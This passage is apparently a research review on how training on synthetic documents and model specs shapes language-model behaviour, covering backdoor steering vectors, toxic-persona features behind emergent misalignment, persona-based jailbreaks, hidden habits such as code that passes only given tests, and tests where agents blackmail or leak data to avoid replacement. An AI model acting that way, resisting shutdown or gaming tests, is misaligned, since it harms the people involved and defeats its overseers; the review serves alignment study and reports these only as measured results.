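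The backdoor case is the most surprising because a fixed vector produced behaviour that depends on a trigger. When the vector was added at the last token of every prompt, the model made risky choices with the trigger and safe ones without it, with almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the training task. The vector probably changes which earlier tokens the network attends to. If the trigger's token already carries some information that favours risk, attending to it more is enough to produce a risky choice. Wang, Engels and colleagues found preliminary support for this when they restored the original attention queries, which determine what the last token attends to, and the trigger stopped working. The model could not report that it had a backdoor, so although it learned the conditional behaviour, it failed at out-of-context reasoning.

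### Does the result cover descriptive text?

Two of the four tasks train the model on demonstrations of choices, and the other two on clues from which it can work out a hidden city or function. None uses descriptive text. In three of the tests, the model learns from examples and then has to describe what it learned, which is the reverse of the 2023 chatbot experiment. The result shows that a simple change can produce out-of-context reasoning, but it doesn't show that training on a sentence about Pangolin works the same way.

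*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to models trained, again on demonstrations, to write insecure code or to manipulate someone into saying a chosen word. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer was enough for the model to describe its own habit, and a single vector recovered nearly all of the effect. The vectors for risky choices and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and steering with one did little to make a model describe the other habit. The two vectors would probably be more similar if models learned about their own habits through a shared representation of themselves, as the self-identification account might suggest.

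A low-rank change isn't always constant, either. An adapter that changes activations in only one direction may still work by varying the size of the change from token to token. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter that recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on reasoning. It also tried steering with the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive, and noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal size of the activations.

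The closest evidence on descriptive text comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents about false facts. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and the model it was trained from on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The average differences still reflected the training topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference corresponded to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model write about cake recipes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

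So training on synthetic documents can leave a constant shift. But the researchers could mostly read only the documents' subject and style from it, and a bias towards the subject of cakes is different from a belief about oven temperatures. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the documents removed most of the shift, although in some cases the model then learned the intended content less well. Slocum and colleagues' models retained many false claims despite such a mix, which suggests that the constant shift is often a by-product of narrow training and that the belief depends on something else.

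### Directions that encode character

If a direction can stand for caution, another might stand for a kind of character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such directions in versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice or insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after the harmful training, then steered the model with the top 1,000.

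The feature with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers, which is causal evidence for the feature's role. There is also correlational evidence, since the feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models in the experiments. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model gave no misaligned answers on the test. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned in models that had been well behaved.

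However, no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't reduce its accuracy, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that harmful training amplifies several personas learned in pretraining, because each makes the bad answers more probable and so lowers the training loss.

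Chen and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2025 with persona vectors. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes their method as an automated way to find the direction for a character trait by contrast, and to link shifts in activations to the behaviour changes that training causes. A simple contrast takes a model's average activations when it shows a trait and subtracts its average activations when it doesn't.

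Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used similar methods to map 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, in three open models. They had each model answer 240 questions in each role and averaged the activations over its answers. The roles varied most along a line from fantastical or theatrical characters to ones like reviewers and analysts, and the ordinary Assistant was almost at the analysts' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the ordinary Assistant minus the average for all the fully played roles.

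A model's position on the axis in one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with whether it would answer a harmful request in the next. Distance from the Assistant is only a crude guide, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Steering the model along the axis tested causation and gave clearer results. Steering away from the Assistant made a model more willing to adopt another persona. For example, when Qwen was asked to be an economist, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made a model harder to manipulate with prompts that assign it a harmful persona.

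Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention called activation capping, which leaves the activations alone unless they drift too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. In the two-number example, with a position of 2 and a minimum of 3, capping would add v once. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

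The axis also exists in base models. Steering them towards the Assistant's end produced more speakers who described themselves as therapists or consultants, and fewer with a religious purpose. This fits the simulator account. However, these findings come from prompted roles, and the findings on the toxic persona come from demonstrations. They show that directions for character exist and can drive behaviour, but not whether training on descriptions changes behaviour through those directions.

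### Causal tests after training on descriptions

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that portray chatbot users as either mostly helpful to others (prosocial) or mostly exploitative (antisocial). Each model then decided how much of $10 to send to a partner who might return some of it. The models trained on antisocial portrayals generally sent less.

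Training moved both the prosocial and antisocial models away from the Assistant on the Assistant Axis, and it moved the antisocial ones further. The prosocial end of the difference between the two resembled the directions for caregiver and altruist, and the antisocial end resembled those for saboteur and spy, far more closely than expected by chance. Taken alone, these correlations suggest that the documents had given the model a new persona and that this persona was withholding the money.

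Kumar and colleagues then intervened on these directions. In their steering tests, they measured the strength of the steering relative to the difference that training had produced between the prosocial and antisocial models.

| Intervention | Effect on money sent | Effect on agreement with the trained claims |
|---|---|---|
| Capping drift from the Assistant | prosocial $5.78 to $5.55; antisocial $4.01 to $3.29 | almost none |
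| Steering along a combined persona direction, up to twice the difference | at most $0.09 | less than 1 percentage point |
| Steering along a negative-emotion direction, up to four times the difference | at most $0.13 | about 0.1 percentage points |

If drift from the Assistant had caused the antisocial models to send less, capping that drift should have narrowed the gap between the two kinds of model. Instead, the gap grew from $1.77 to $2.26, even though the cap was active at more than half of the positions it could affect at the end of the prompt.

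Much stronger steering did change the money sent. At about 80 times the natural difference in emotion, the antisocial models even sent more than the prosocial ones. But steering that strong takes the network far outside its normal range, so the result is little evidence of what training did. The choice of directions is a better reason for caution. The tests used directions for known roles, traits and emotions, but not the full average difference in activations between the prosocial and antisocial models, which might have changed the money sent without such strong steering.

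### Does the network represent the claims as true?

The belief account predicts that training makes the network represent what the documents say as true. Kumar and colleagues fitted a truth probe to the original Qwen model, using simple statements about cities and Spanish translations, and applied it unchanged to the trained models. In each model, the probe scored the account of chatbot users from that model's training documents as more true than the competing accounts, and the result held when the researchers negated the statements. In a second model, OLMo, training lowered the scores of all the accounts, but lowered the score of the account it was trained on the least. The results therefore support the claim that the network represents that account as more true than the others, but are less clear on whether the network represents it as true.

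Slocum and colleagues give another reason not to rely on such a probe alone. They trained one on general knowledge and applied it to false facts that Llama 3.3 70B had learned either from a prompt or from documents. In both cases, it usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, except for the most absurd claims. But the prompted models, unlike those trained on documents, tended to back down when challenged, so a standard probe can classify a statement as true even when the model doesn't hold to it.

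In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model by training it on documents. The test also included 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on all but one of the 60 topics, and tested it on the one left out. If training had made a false fact indistinguishable from real knowledge, the probe should be unable to pick it out.

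The probe caught most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated earlier. The model may still believe a false fact that the probe catches. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe was using features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been partly detecting the style of the documents from which the model learned the fact.

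Plausible implanted claims can therefore become very similar to real knowledge inside the network, while implausible ones usually keep some trace of having been implanted. This fits the earlier finding that models defended plausible implanted facts better. It is hard to explain if training adds the same "this is true" vector for every claim.

### Moving the change to another model

In October 2026, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, showed that the effect of a set of documents can be moved from one version of a model to another. They call this grafting. They train an adapter on the documents using the base model, then add the resulting weight change Δ to the version that has already had post-training:

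θ(post) + Δ = θ(base) + Δ + (θ(post) − θ(base))

The right-hand side treats document training and post-training as separate changes to the base model that can be added together. In real training, the changes may not add up this way, because each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced.

They tested four of the hidden habits from Sheshadri and colleagues' *AuditBench*, including a concern for animal welfare and a tendency to write code that passes only the given tests. The table shows how strongly each model believed in the companies and AI systems invented for the documents, and how much its answers showed the habit, both scored out of 100.

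| Model | Version | Belief in the invented names | Expression of the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | no documents | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | documents after post-training | 95 | 61 |
| Qwen3-14B | grafted | 98 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no documents | 39 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | documents after post-training | 95 | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | grafted | 98 | 43 |

Grafting also did less damage. Training Qwen on the documents after post-training made it give Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the grafted model and 1% for the original. This side effect looks like an indiscriminate shift towards treating names as real, and grafting shows that a model can learn the documents' content with much less of it.

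The Llama results matter more for transfer. With both methods, the model scored near the maximum for belief in the invented names, but the grafted model gained only about a third as much of the habit. The belief score covers only whether the companies and systems exist, so it doesn't prove that both models had learned the description of the habit equally well. Even so, within the same architecture, a model can learn content from the documents without gaining the behaviour they describe to the same degree, depending on which version of the model the researchers trained.

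Nutter and colleagues also grafted a change learned from chat demonstrations of bad medical and financial advice. At normal strength, it produced almost no emergent misalignment, compared with rates of 15% and 17% when they trained the post-trained model directly. Multiplying the change by 2.5 to 3 raised the rates to between 12% and 16%. Grafts made from documents generally worked at normal strength, which suggests that what a model learns from documents depends less on post-training than what it learns from demonstrations does.

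Researchers grafted the effect of training on documents about the values an AI should have onto a 120-billion-weight Nvidia model. In a test, the grafted version resorted to blackmail in 1.2% of cases, compared with 37% for a version without the documents. The graft was learned before the model had been trained as an assistant. This counts against versions of the self-identification and instruction accounts that require the model to be an assistant already when it is trained on the text.

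### A rival explanation, or the form the others take?

A change in representation is by itself compatible with the other accounts. If the model comes to treat a description as true of the Assistant, form a belief about users, or remember an instruction, something in its activations must differ. The toxic persona feature, for example, is the kind of internal change we would expect if the simulator account were right. The fifth account conflicts with the others only in its strict form, which says that adding the same vector on every input is enough to change the behaviour, whatever the text means.

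The strict form, in which training adds a single vector to every input, cannot explain how one model learned the habits of seven chatbots at once in 2023, because that vector would push all seven towards the same behaviour. The backdoor result does not solve this problem, because its trigger apparently already had some connection with risk, while nothing connected Pangolin with German before training. A separate vector for each name would work, as it did for the codenamed cities, but the network would then have to store which vector belongs to which name, and that is most of the description's content.

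Behaviour that depends on who the counterpart is presents a similar difficulty. When the partner had a record of keeping nearly all the money, the original Qwen model sent $3.93 to a person and $3.64 to a random device with the same record. The antisocial models sent $0.08 to the person and $7.19 to the device. A vector that simply made the model less generous would have lowered both amounts. A fixed vector might still produce this pattern if the network already treated people and devices very differently, but then its existing picture of people would be doing much of the explaining, as the belief account says. (The contrast was smaller in OLMo, whose antisocial version sent $1.50 to a person and $3.50 to a device.)

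Looking inside the network may still help to explain why a model can recite a description without following it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a question would change without a hint, and to keep its answers mostly unchanged by the training. They then copied activations from one prompt into another. Copies that shifted the answer also shifted the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained only on the explanations. How far a model's explanations and behaviour share the same internal processes therefore depends on the training, and ordinary training on documents does nothing to make them share these processes.

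Wang, Engels and colleagues propose that fine-tuning works by finding a representation that the model already has and that other parts of the network already use. If so, descriptions should transfer best for behaviours the model already represents well. Pangolin's German fits this prediction poorly, since the largest GPT-3 model surely represented German well but scored zero on that task under the main prompt.

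## Is it what the text claims, or only its topic and examples?

Training a model on false facts about baking can make it more likely to bring up cakes in general. The documents' topic can explain this without their specific claims about oven temperatures. According to the salience account, most transfer works this way, and a description's topic and examples matter much more than what it asserts.

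On this account, text about a subject makes related concepts easier to evoke, whatever the text claims about it. A thousand articles saying that AIs never cheat might therefore make cheating come up almost as often as a thousand saying that they always do. Documents that researchers call descriptions also often contain examples of what someone does when faced with a choice. A model could imitate these examples without using the general statement around them.

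If the topic causes the change in behaviour, documents that make opposite claims about it should have similar effects. If the examples cause the change, removing them should prevent it.

Some simple arithmetic helps with the comparison of opposite documents. Let e₊ be the change in how often a model shows a behaviour after training on documents that describe it, and e₋ the change after training on documents that describe the opposite. Both changes are relative to a model trained on neither. Then

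shared effect = (e₊ + e₋) / 2

opposed effect = (e₊ − e₋) / 2

The opposed effect is zero if only the topic matters, and the shared effect is zero if only the claims matter and both sets of documents are equally persuasive. These rules are approximate, because a percentage that starts near 0 or 100 has little room to move in one direction.

A more fine-grained version of the topic explanation is harder to rule out. OpenAI gives an example from its work on whether models seek reward, in which documents say that a grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) to ordinary loops. If the model then writes more list comprehensions, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, but the documents may also just have made list comprehensions more salient. Documents saying that the grader prefers loops would not distinguish these explanations, because they would presumably make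 loops more salient. OpenAI instead puts the grader in conflict with another authority, so that the model has to choose between them.

### Pretraining on text about good and bad AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) tested documents that show AIs behaving in opposite ways by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model received this text unchanged. Another received it after a word filter had removed most text about AI. Two more received the unchanged text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face a high-stakes choice. The AIs act well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

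The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with an aligned and a misaligned option. The prompt included a statement that the model was an AI assistant. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. The team also generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations for the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but none for the 1,503 based on a textbook. The table gives the results before any post-training.

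| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

On the article questions, each set of documents moved the model toward the behaviour it described. The opposed effect is 21 percentage points, and the shared effect is a 15-point fall in misaligned choices. On the textbook questions, both effects are 17 points because the documents about misaligned AIs changed nothing. Both sets covered the same situations, and each explained why the AI had avoided the other option, so the topic alone can't account for the difference between their effects, though it could account for a good part of the improvement.

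The results may also be lopsided because the web already contains so much text about AIs going wrong that another 1% adds little. Removing ordinary text about AI improved the filtered model's choices, which supports this explanation. If that text helped by making safety concepts salient, removing it should have made the choices worse. Ignorance doesn't explain the improvement, because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, and the filtered model moved further from 50%.

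The topic looked more important after post-training. All the models had the same supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs then made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text, but more than the one trained on documents about aligned AIs. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to target in post-training if the model has already seen plenty of it. On a personality questionnaire, a base model trained on filtered text plus documents about misaligned AIs also had the lowest scores for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

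But whether the text portrayed AIs as aligned or misaligned continued to matter. When the team added the documents about misaligned AIs only late in training, some of the resulting models still made more misaligned choices after post-training.

It is harder here to dismiss the idea that the examples change the model's behaviour. Each article question had an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind, which show an AI making the sort of choice the question is about. They are written in the third person, but *Alignment Pretraining* at one point calls them targeted demonstrations. The team also tried two collections of fiction about good AIs, one of which included classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to feature a loyal AI companion. Both worked much less well than the scenario documents. The researchers think the main reason may be that the scenario documents resemble the test, though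 they also note that many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery.

### The same documents in a larger reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported testing the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, or about 340 million tokens. A second trained on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have strengthened or masked the documents' effect.

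On the two-option questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs scored best of the three and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored worst, as expected from the documents. The gaps between copies were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies scored much higher than the 6.9-billion-weight models had.

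OpenAI then used seven chat tests that were less like the documents. They included a blackmail scenario, questions about the model's goals, and conversations selected from ChatGPT traffic because they tend to elicit deception. The two copies trained on documents scored similarly on five tests. The copy trained on documents about aligned AIs did better on blackmail, while the copy trained on documents about *misaligned* AIs did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well as the copy without documents on every test, and clearly better on those two. This is close to what the topic part of the salience account predicts.

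The agentic tests, in which a model acts over several steps, showed no consistent effect of either kind. Some tested for covert rule-breaking, and others used coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on documents about aligned AIs did best on tests of collusion with another agent and falsification of logs, but worst on a test that involved verifying a long document. The three copies' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly. If the documents made alignment more salient, that did not visibly improve behaviour on these tests.

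OpenAI tentatively suggests that the improvement in chat came from the greater salience of AI alignment, not from the particular scenarios in the documents. On this view, a model might learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning if alignment failures are more salient to it. *Alignment Pretraining* interprets its results as evidence that models learn expectations about how AIs behave and then fulfil them. The two conclusions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the claims made a difference on questions close to the documents but little consistent difference elsewhere.

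In OpenAI's comparison, the third copy received no extra documents, so the chat results don't show that documents about alignment were necessary. A fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens about gardening might also have improved. OpenAI also mentions that the documents could have made the models better at recognising tests, which would be an effect of the topic but wouldn't improve their behaviour elsewhere. Salience alone also doesn't predict whether behaviour will get better or worse, because a model could respond to a more salient kind of misconduct by avoiding it or committing it.

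### Assigning ships by charter or by cost

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, included the control that OpenAI lacked. They invented a world called Dispatch, in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and wrote two sets of documents about it. The clerks follow a written charter in one set and choose the cheapest crew in the other. They trained a control model on unrelated web text instead.

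The charter never mentions cost. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the voyage, holds any required specialty and has made fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year. If crews are tied, the clerk picks the one that has waited longest since its last assignment. If they are still tied, the clerk picks the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and then the one with the lowest registry rank. Because prices are independent of these criteria, the researchers could generate some problems in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew and others in which it wasn't.

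After training on the documents and some general instruction data, every model was fine-tuned on 8,192 problems where both rules gave the same answer. These problems taught the models the task without favouring either motive. The table shows how often each model then chose the charter's crew when the two rules disagreed, and the shared and opposed effects in percentage points. GLM-4.5-Air is an open model with about 110 billion weights.

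| Model | Control | Charter documents | Cost documents | Shared effect | Opposed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% | 90% | 5% | 10.5 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 75% | 12% | 0.5 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 12% | 16.5 | 26.5 |

The opposed effect is the larger one in all three models, so it matters a great deal which documents about AI clerks a model has trained on. (A still smaller Gemma model was unaffected by any amount of either kind, and a little conflicting fine-tuning data overrides much of the effect in the others.)

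This test doesn't rule out the more fine-grained topic explanation, in which a model might give more weight to whatever features of a crew its documents made prominent, without having learned anything about how AI clerks behave. The charter documents discuss deferrals and registry ranks, while the cost documents discuss daily rates and mobilisation fees. Baines and colleagues set up the generation so that neither set would mention the other rule in order to reject it.

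Other experiments make this less likely as a general explanation. One of Hu and colleagues' two corpora increased hacking and the other reduced it, although both used the relevant words about equally often. Kumar and colleagues' opposing descriptions of chatbot users also had different effects on behaviour.

### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

Seven clauses of the charter can decide which crew gets a voyage. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the models on problems where the charter and the price gave different answers and the charter's answer was always correct. Only five of the clauses ever decided the answer, while the other two, the weekly limit on voyages and the tie-break on deferrals, appeared in the documents but never decided a fine-tuning problem.

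All the models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, including the controls, which had never trained on the charter documents. The two rules that weren't demonstrated were therefore a better test of the documents' effect. Training on the documents raised adherence to these two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 27B. GLM still broke them in nearly half the cases, even after training on 190 million tokens about a charter that contains them.

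Some of this gain may have come from imitating worked examples, which about half the charter documents contained. In one memo, for instance, four crews are tied on voyages and waiting time, and the run goes to Pearltide because it has the most deferrals. When Baines and colleagues replaced the documents containing worked examples of the two rules with the same amount of text explaining the rules in general terms, the gain shrank in both models.

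The gain was reported as "reduced by a factor of 0.73" in GLM and 0.35 in Gemma 27B, but these numbers could be the share of the gain that was lost or the share that remained.

| Model | Gain with worked examples | Gain left if the factor is the share lost | Gain left if the factor is the share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 34 points | about 9 points | about 25 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11 points | about 7 points | about 4 points |

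On either reading, both the examples and the general explanations contributed something. The 27B result is too small to support much. The charter documents also gave no major improvement on the undemonstrated rules in Gemma 12B, with or without worked examples.

### Removing every worked example

In a further experiment on Gemma 12B, which gave clearer results, Baines and colleagues removed the worked examples for every clause and for the cost rule, then fine-tuned the models on the problems where both rules agree. Charter choices had risen from 22% to 65% with the usual documents, but rose only to 37% without worked examples, about a third of the original gain.

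Removing the worked examples from the cost documents made little difference. The model chose the cheapest crew 81% of the time with them and 79% without them, compared with 69% for the control. The contrast with the charter documents counts against the view that examples help only because the model copies them. Choosing the lowest total is a familiar rule that needs no example, whereas the charter's order of tie-breaks is arbitrary and easy to get wrong. A new human clerk would probably also want to see the charter's rules applied to a case. The worked examples may therefore have helped the model learn those rules. One could check this by asking a model trained without the examples to state the rules. If it could state them perfectly but still didn't follow them, poor understanding would not be the explanation.

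The effect of description alone may be smaller than 15 points, for two reasons. First, the explanatory documents weren't completely free of examples. One memo states that a clerk must prefer a crew with three deferrals to an otherwise equal crew with one. Second, most of the results come from one training run per condition. The Gemma 12B controls chose the charter's crew between 18% and 29% of the time across runs with different amounts of unrelated text, so 37% is not far above their range.

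In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 3,000 machine-written documents, such as institutional reports, that link helpful AI assistants with compassion for animals and present concern for animal welfare as a normal part of competent work. They deliberately avoided teaching specific behaviours, and the documents contain no direct statement that one should care about animals. On 26 questions about the treatment of animals, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on compassionate answers to questions.

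This shows that documents can have a large effect without demonstrating the tested behaviour. It is weaker evidence against the topic explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh wanted the documents to repeat phrases about welfare and sentient beings, and a model that brings up animal suffering more often could score higher on such a test. They did find that the compassion extended to humans, which a tendency to bring up animals wouldn't explain. But they trained no model on documents presenting indifference to animals as normal, so the effects of opposite claims can't be compared. The comparison with question-and-answer training is also uneven, because the documents supplied about 5.1 million tokens to learn from and the answers about 0.19 million.

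Evidence from using written principles more directly is mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, July 2026) found benefits in several settings, but these were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure or a conflict after supervised fine-tuning.

### The invented rules of Python 4

Baines and colleagues also invented a programming language called Python 4. Fine-tuning again demonstrated only some of the rules in the documents, including ending every line with two semicolons and counting list positions from one. Four other rules appeared only in the documents, including writing AND in capitals and putting underscores in large numbers, as in 12_000.

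Without the documents, models used the four undemonstrated rules in about 1% of cases or fewer. With them, the rate was between 48% and 75% before any fine-tuning on Python 4 tasks. The team then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 1,024 examples, 90% of which were correct Python 4 solutions that happened not to use these four rules.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
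|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Use of the demonstrated rules rose over the same period, from 76% to 91% in GLM. The models also got better at solving problems whose reference solutions relied on the undemonstrated rules, but mostly by avoiding those rules, such as by multiplying two matrices without the language's built-in operator.

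This fall is expected if the model was imitating code. Documents about a programming language contain plenty of code to copy, as the team's sample document does, and the fine-tuning then supplied newer code without the four features. The fall is harder to explain if the model was acting on a general belief about Python 4, because nothing in the new examples implied that the rules had changed. But GLM wrote large numbers with underscores slightly more often after 1,024 examples than before. And in a reasoning model that began with very low rates, reinforcement learning raised use of the undemonstrated rules to around 20%, while use of the demonstrated ones rose above 70%.

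### Learning a link between two things

Documents can also give a reason for a model's preference, such as that it likes cream cheese because cream cheese is affordable, or because cream cheese is American. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents like these to influence what a model learns when it is later fine-tuned to like cream cheese. If the model has learned this reason from the documents, the fine-tuning should also make it favour affordable things, or America, more than it otherwise would. If only the topic matters, the documents should have much the same effect whether or not the fine-tuning follows.

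Baines and colleagues reran the experiment on six open models and calculated

interaction = [T(documents, fine-tuning) − T(no documents, fine-tuning)] − [T(documents, no fine-tuning) − T(no documents, no fine-tuning)]

where T is how strongly the model favours affordability or America. The expression is zero if the documents simply add the same amount in both cases. It was clearly above zero in six of the twelve tests, marginally so in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. The documents about America by themselves made models more favourable to America, and in three models the effect was actually stronger without the fine-tuning on cream cheese. The models sometimes learned the connection, then, but a good part of what looked like learning it was a pull towards the subject.

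### How much transfer is left?

No experiment has completely removed the influence of topic and examples, but the Gemma 12B results allow an estimate. With the usual Dispatch documents, the charter and cost versions of the model differed by 53 percentage points in how often they chose the charter's crew. Without worked examples, the charter version chose it 37% of the time and the cost version 14%, a difference of 23 points. That difference excludes the general effect of text about AI clerks and the effect of most of the examples, and it is a little under half of the original. Some of it may still come from differences in vocabulary between the two sets of documents.

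The 2023 chatbot experiment is a second case. The descriptions of Raccoon contained no examples, yet the largest model still usually gave opposites, though with help from other chatbots' demonstrations. A text's claims can therefore change behaviour without worked examples, at least when the test concerns the same chatbot or the same kind of decision as the text. In OpenAI's chat and agentic tests, which resembled the documents less, whether the AIs in the text had behaved well or badly made little consistent difference.

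## Why do the effects often disappear after further training?

An assistant usually goes through much more training after it is trained on the documents, and their effects often fade during it. Hu and colleagues' models mostly stopped their worst behaviour after realistic post-training, and in OpenAI's comparison, documents about good and bad AIs made no consistent difference to how the finished models acted as agents. Other experiments found effects that lasted or even grew, but in most of those the later training was consistent with the documents or unrelated to them. A small amount of training that contradicted the documents often cancelled their effect, and in one case reinforcement learning weakened it without contradicting them.

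### Two models with the same taste in cheese

An assistant's preference for cream cheese over Brie could reflect thrift, a fondness for American products, or just a taste in cheese. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used documents to control which of these a model would learn from conversations that showed only the preference.

They began with two model specs, which are texts that set out how a developer wants its model to behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by American values. They generated documents discussing each spec, trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on each set, and then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

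The copies came to differ on subjects that the conversations never touched. The copy that had read about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations. The conditioning formula from the simulator account explains this easily, because a liking for cream cheese is about as likely from a thrifty character as from a patriotic one, so the prior decides between them. (The result was much less consistent when Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models.)

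Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, in which an AI agent that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. They wrote a spec, based partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations in line with the spec, some with written reasoning.

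| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

After training on the documents, Qwen2.5 needed only about one-fortieth as many conversations to reach a given level of good behaviour. But when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 on enough conversations that included reasoning, it did about as well without the documents, with misconduct near zero either way. The advantage from the documents can therefore disappear because later training teaches the same behaviour. The test may also have become too easy to show any remaining difference.

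### Less blackmail, even after reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a scenario where an AI can use knowledge of an affair to avoid being decommissioned.

Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. But they showed characters behaving well and explained their reasons, so the result doesn't show the effect of description alone.

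Kutasov and colleagues tested whether such gains last by applying reinforcement learning to four versions of a Haiku-class model, one of the smaller Claude models. Three of the four had already trained on constitution documents. Afterwards, those three still did better than the fourth on tests of misconduct and on questions about the constitution.

That is good evidence that the effects persist, but the conditions were favourable. The reinforcement learning used environments that target harmlessness, so the rewards encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

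The researchers also checked whether the models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions and to blackmail less. Reinforcement learning weakened this link by improving factual recall without improving the open-ended answers, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

Anthropic applied these methods to its commercial models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and reported improvements. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts.

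### Quarantine mode after ordinary chat training

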